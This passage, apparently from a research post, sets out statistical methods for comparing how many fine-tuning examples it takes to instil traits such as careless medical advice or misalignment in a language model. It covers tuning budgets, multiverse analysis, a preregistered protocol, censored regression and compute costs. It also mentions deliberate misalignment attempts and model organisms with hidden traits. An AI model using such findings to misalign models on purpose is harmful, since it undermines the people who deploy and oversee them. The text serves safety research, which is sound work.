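*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) suggests reporting the best result a user can expect after a given number of random trials. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) also compares optimisers, using four tuning budgets, the smallest of which is a single run.

The same calculation works for traits. Suppose someone picks one of the two learning rates at random for each trial and keeps the lowest count. The typical results (averages on a logarithmic scale) are:

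| Random trials | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A | 268 | 155 | 103 |
| Trait B | 210 | 152 | 119 |

Trait B is easier to instil in a single attempt, but trait A is easier for someone who makes four. The first column is more realistic for a company worried about stray data, because nobody there is tuning the recipe to bring out bad behaviour. Someone trying to misalign a model on purpose might well make four attempts.

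### The range over reasonable recipes

Comparing methods only at their best settings also hides how much a result depends on those settings. In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) re-examined a fine-tuning method for summarising text. At its best settings, the method scored 44.7 for word overlap with reference summaries, and the best baseline scored 44.2. Averaged over all 30 runs in the method's original search grid, its score fell to 41.1, so the baseline did better. The main cause was the strength of a penalty on the model's changes, which accounted for 15% of the variation in scores, while random seeds accounted for 0.7%.

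Psychologists use the term "multiverse analysis" for a study that repeats an analysis under every reasonable set of choices. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) brought the idea to machine learning in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*. They compared two optimisers, Adam and the older SGD with momentum, at 96 combinations of settings to examine a dispute over which trains better image classifiers. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates, but Adam did better below about 10⁻³, so researchers could reach either conclusion depending on the learning rate they chose.

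Sometimes one side of a comparison wins at every setting. Gröger and colleagues compared LoRA with a simpler "shift adapter" on a model pretrained on 9 billion tokens. The shift adapter got the model to answer in at most 6 writing systems at any learning rate, while LoRA reached 39 to 41 at three of its rates, so choosing a different one of those three would not reverse the result.

It is hard to decide which recipes are reasonable, and Hagmann and colleagues acknowledge that no formal criteria exist for setting the ranges. Adding recipes can only widen the spread of ratios, and one absurd learning rate can make any ranking look fragile. The experimenter should therefore set the limits before training. For example, she could use the twentyfold span between the published learning rates mentioned at the start and exclude recipes that make the model incoherent. She should report the highest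 and lowest ratios and how many recipes favour each trait.

### A protocol

A study that wants all three quantities could proceed as follows:

1. Before training, fix the threshold, the prompts, the range of recipes and the smallest difference worth reporting.
2. Write several independent datasets for each trait.
3. Train on nested subsets of each dataset at every combination of three learning rates and three ranks.
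4. Run one arm with the number of epochs fixed and another with the number of updates fixed.
5. Choose each trait's best recipe on the tuning prompts, then retrain and measure the count on the test prompts.
6. Put control behaviours and a control model through the same procedure.

Fixing the plan in advance prevents the experimenter from choosing whichever threshold gives the neatest result. But *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that a preregistered study with one set of choices still can't show how much its conclusion depends on them. The experimenter should therefore register the whole grid of recipes. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) similarly advises researchers to choose the unit for measuring resource use before they know which method performs best. For traits, that means choosing whether to count examples, tokens or updates.

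Step 3 crosses the learning rate with the rank because the best value of one can depend on the other. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the best learning rate for ordinary LoRA on mathematics data fell from 10⁻³ at rank 2 to 7 × 10⁻⁵ at rank 512. The scaling constant α rose with the rank, as it did in the rank sweep by Mukherjee and colleagues, and holding α fixed should remove much of the fall in the best rate. The best rate also depended on the data, and at ranks 64 and 128 it was three times as high for code as for mathematics.

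Varying one setting at a time can miss interactions between settings. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), which traces how fine-tuned behaviours arise inside a model, found that on one of its measures the rank made a difference only at higher learning rates. Someone who varied the rank only at a low learning rate would have concluded that it didn't matter.

The two arms in step 4 help separate a need for more examples from a need for more updates. Suppose A needs 400 examples and B needs 100 when every run lasts three epochs, but they need 120 and 90 when every run has 300 updates. Most of the fourfold difference then comes from A needing more updates.

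The bird references used by Kane and colleagues would work as a control behaviour. If careless medical advice takes 250 examples and bird references take 260, the count gives no reason to think that the model was already inclined to be careless. The control model can be a copy trained on benign answers to matched prompts. A model organism with a hidden form of the trait would also be useful. It should need fewer examples than the ordinary model, and if it doesn't, the procedure probably can't detect a leaning.

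### Testing for an interaction

The analysis is a regression on the logarithm of the count:

log₂ n* = μ + T + R + (T × R) + d + e

T is the effect of the trait, and R is the effect of the recipe. The interaction, T × R, is the part of the recipe's effect that differs between traits. The term d is the dataset's own deviation, and e is the remaining noise.

In the two-rate example, the baseline is trait A at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, where μ is 9.64, the base-2 logarithm of 800 examples. Switching to trait B subtracts 1 doubling, and raising the learning rate subtracts 3.15. Doing both subtracts both amounts but adds back 1.29, which is the interaction. The ratio between the traits therefore changes by a factor of 2^1.29, or about 2.4, between the two learning rates. A regression without the interaction term would estimate a single B-to-A ratio of 0.78, which is wrong at both rates.

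An interaction this large reverses the order of the traits, so they have no single ranking. A smaller interaction may change only the size of the difference. If B needs twice as many examples as A at one learning rate and six times as many at another, A is easier to instil at both.

To test for an interaction, Hagmann and colleagues fit one regression with the interaction term and one without it, then compare how probable the data are under each. Bell and colleagues make a similar comparison with a more flexible model. They report that batch size and learning rate interact in their effect on accuracy, but their data favour that conclusion by less than two to one, which is weak evidence. Before treating an interaction as negligible, the experimenter should check that its confidence interval lies within a margin she set beforehand, as with parallel curves.

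She should treat the datasets as a random factor, a sample from all the datasets she could have written for each trait. Her statistical model should also let the effect of the recipe vary between datasets. Suppose raising the learning rate lowers the count by 2.2, 3.1 and 4.1 doublings in A's three datasets, and by 1.0, 1.9 and 2.7 in B's. The interaction, which is the difference between the two average drops, is about 1.3 doublings, but its 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 3.3. Writing more datasets would narrow this interval, but training more seeds on the same six would hardly change it.

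### Censored counts in the regression

Mishandling censored counts can hide an interaction. Suppose the largest dataset has 400 examples, so at the lower learning rate the experimenter knows only that A needs more than 400. If she records this as 400, the two traits appear tied at that rate, and the interaction shrinks from 1.29 doublings to 0.29. Dropping the count is no better, because it leaves her with no result for A at that rate.

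Censored regression uses only what she knows. For an ordinary count, it asks how probable that value is under the model. For a count above N, it uses the probability of any value above N:

P(n* > N) = 1 − Φ((log₂ N − m)/σ)

Here m is the predicted log₂ count, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, measured in doublings, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, the probability of a count above 400 is 76% if the predicted count is 512, but only 2% if it is 200. The fit therefore moves towards higher predictions without treating 400 as the true count. How far it moves depends on the assumed normal distribution, so the estimate will still be poor for a trait whose counts are mostly censored.

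If a run fails because training diverged, recording it as "more than 400" implies that enough extra examples would produce the trait, which may be false. *Survey of Optimizers* recommends reporting unstable runs and failed regions separately.

### What the full design costs

With two traits, seven dataset sizes, three learning rates, three ranks and five seeds, the number of training runs is

2 × 7 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 630

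The 630 runs give 90 learning curves, each of which yields one count. Kane and colleagues used 291 GPU-hours for 993 short fine-tuning runs on 8-billion-parameter models, or about 18 minutes per run. At that rate, 630 runs would take about 185 GPU-hours. Their runs on models of around 30 billion parameters took about one GPU-hour each, so 630 runs at that size would take about 630 GPU-hours. If each model answers 200 test prompts, the judge must also score 126,000 responses.

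That total covers one dataset per trait and one arm of the protocol. Five datasets per trait with five seeds each would take 3,150 runs, while five datasets with one seed each would keep the total at 630. The experimenter then can't separate the variation due to seeds from the variation due to datasets, but she doesn't need to do that to compare the traits.

The second arm adds 540 runs if the two arms share their runs at one dataset size. Running it only at each trait's best recipe adds 60 runs. The table shows some ways to shrink the main design.

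| Design | Runs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | 630 | |
| Rate and rank varied one at a time | 350 | Most combinations of rate and rank |
| Full crossing, three-run search for each count | 270 | The shape of the curve and other thresholds |
| Three rates at one rank | 210 | Any effect of rank |
| 36 tuning runs, then curves at each trait's best recipe | 106 | The range over recipes |
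| One recipe | 70 | Any effect of the recipe |

The three-run search is the interval-splitting method described earlier. Seven sizes leave eight possible intervals, so three runs are enough, but a misleading early result can send the search to the wrong end of the range.

Domingues and colleagues used only one recipe and one seed because more would have taken too much computing power. This let them cover 104 combinations of model and harmful dataset. Because they used only one seed, their confidence intervals reflect variation in the test items but not between training runs.

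### Choosing what to cross

A small pilot can show which settings need crossing. The experimenter could train both traits at the extremes of each range, with two learning rates, two ranks and three dataset sizes, which takes 24 runs. Suppose the ratios of B's count to A's are:

| | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The learning rate changes the ratio by a factor of about 2.4, and the rank by about 1.1. If each count is as precise as in the two-rate example, the 95% interval for each factor extends by a factor of about 1.2 in either direction. She should cross the learning rate and can probably fix the rank, which saves 420 runs. The pilot has only one dataset per trait, so it might miss an effect of rank that appears with other examples.

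A setting can have a large effect on both counts and still be safe to hold fixed. If a higher rank halved the counts for both traits, their ratio wouldn't change. Google's general version of this rule is that fixing a nuisance setting does more damage the more that setting interacts with the variable under study.

Holding batch size constant may do little harm if the learning rate is well chosen, but batch size can still affect a ranking. When Lee and colleagues trained the LoRA variant PiSSA at a low learning rate and tuned only the batch size, accuracy peaked at 16.1%. With a well-chosen learning rate, it reached about 20.6% at any of the three batch sizes. However, Wen and colleagues disagree with another careful benchmark about which optimisers are best, and their initial investigation suggests that the main reason is the other team's much smaller batches.

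The pilot should measure counts, because final elicitation rates can be misleading. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports that its misalignment results were largely robust to learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. This is not a good reason to hold the learning rate fixed, because those models had finished training on datasets of fixed size, and ordinary fine-tuning had levelled off by the second epoch. Two learning rates can lead to the same plateau even if one needs several times as many examples to reach 50%.

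If many settings might matter, sampling recipes takes fewer runs than testing every combination. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) notes that multiverse analyses typically contain thousands of versions, and uses samples to estimate how sensitive the outcome is to each choice. An experimenter could draw 30 recipes that vary in learning rate, rank, batch size and epochs, and train both traits with each one. With the three-run search, that takes 180 runs. Because both traits are trained with every recipe, each recipe gives its own ratio. A regression on the 30 ratios then shows which settings change the ratio most, though the individual ratios would be too noisy to support strong conclusions about any one recipe.
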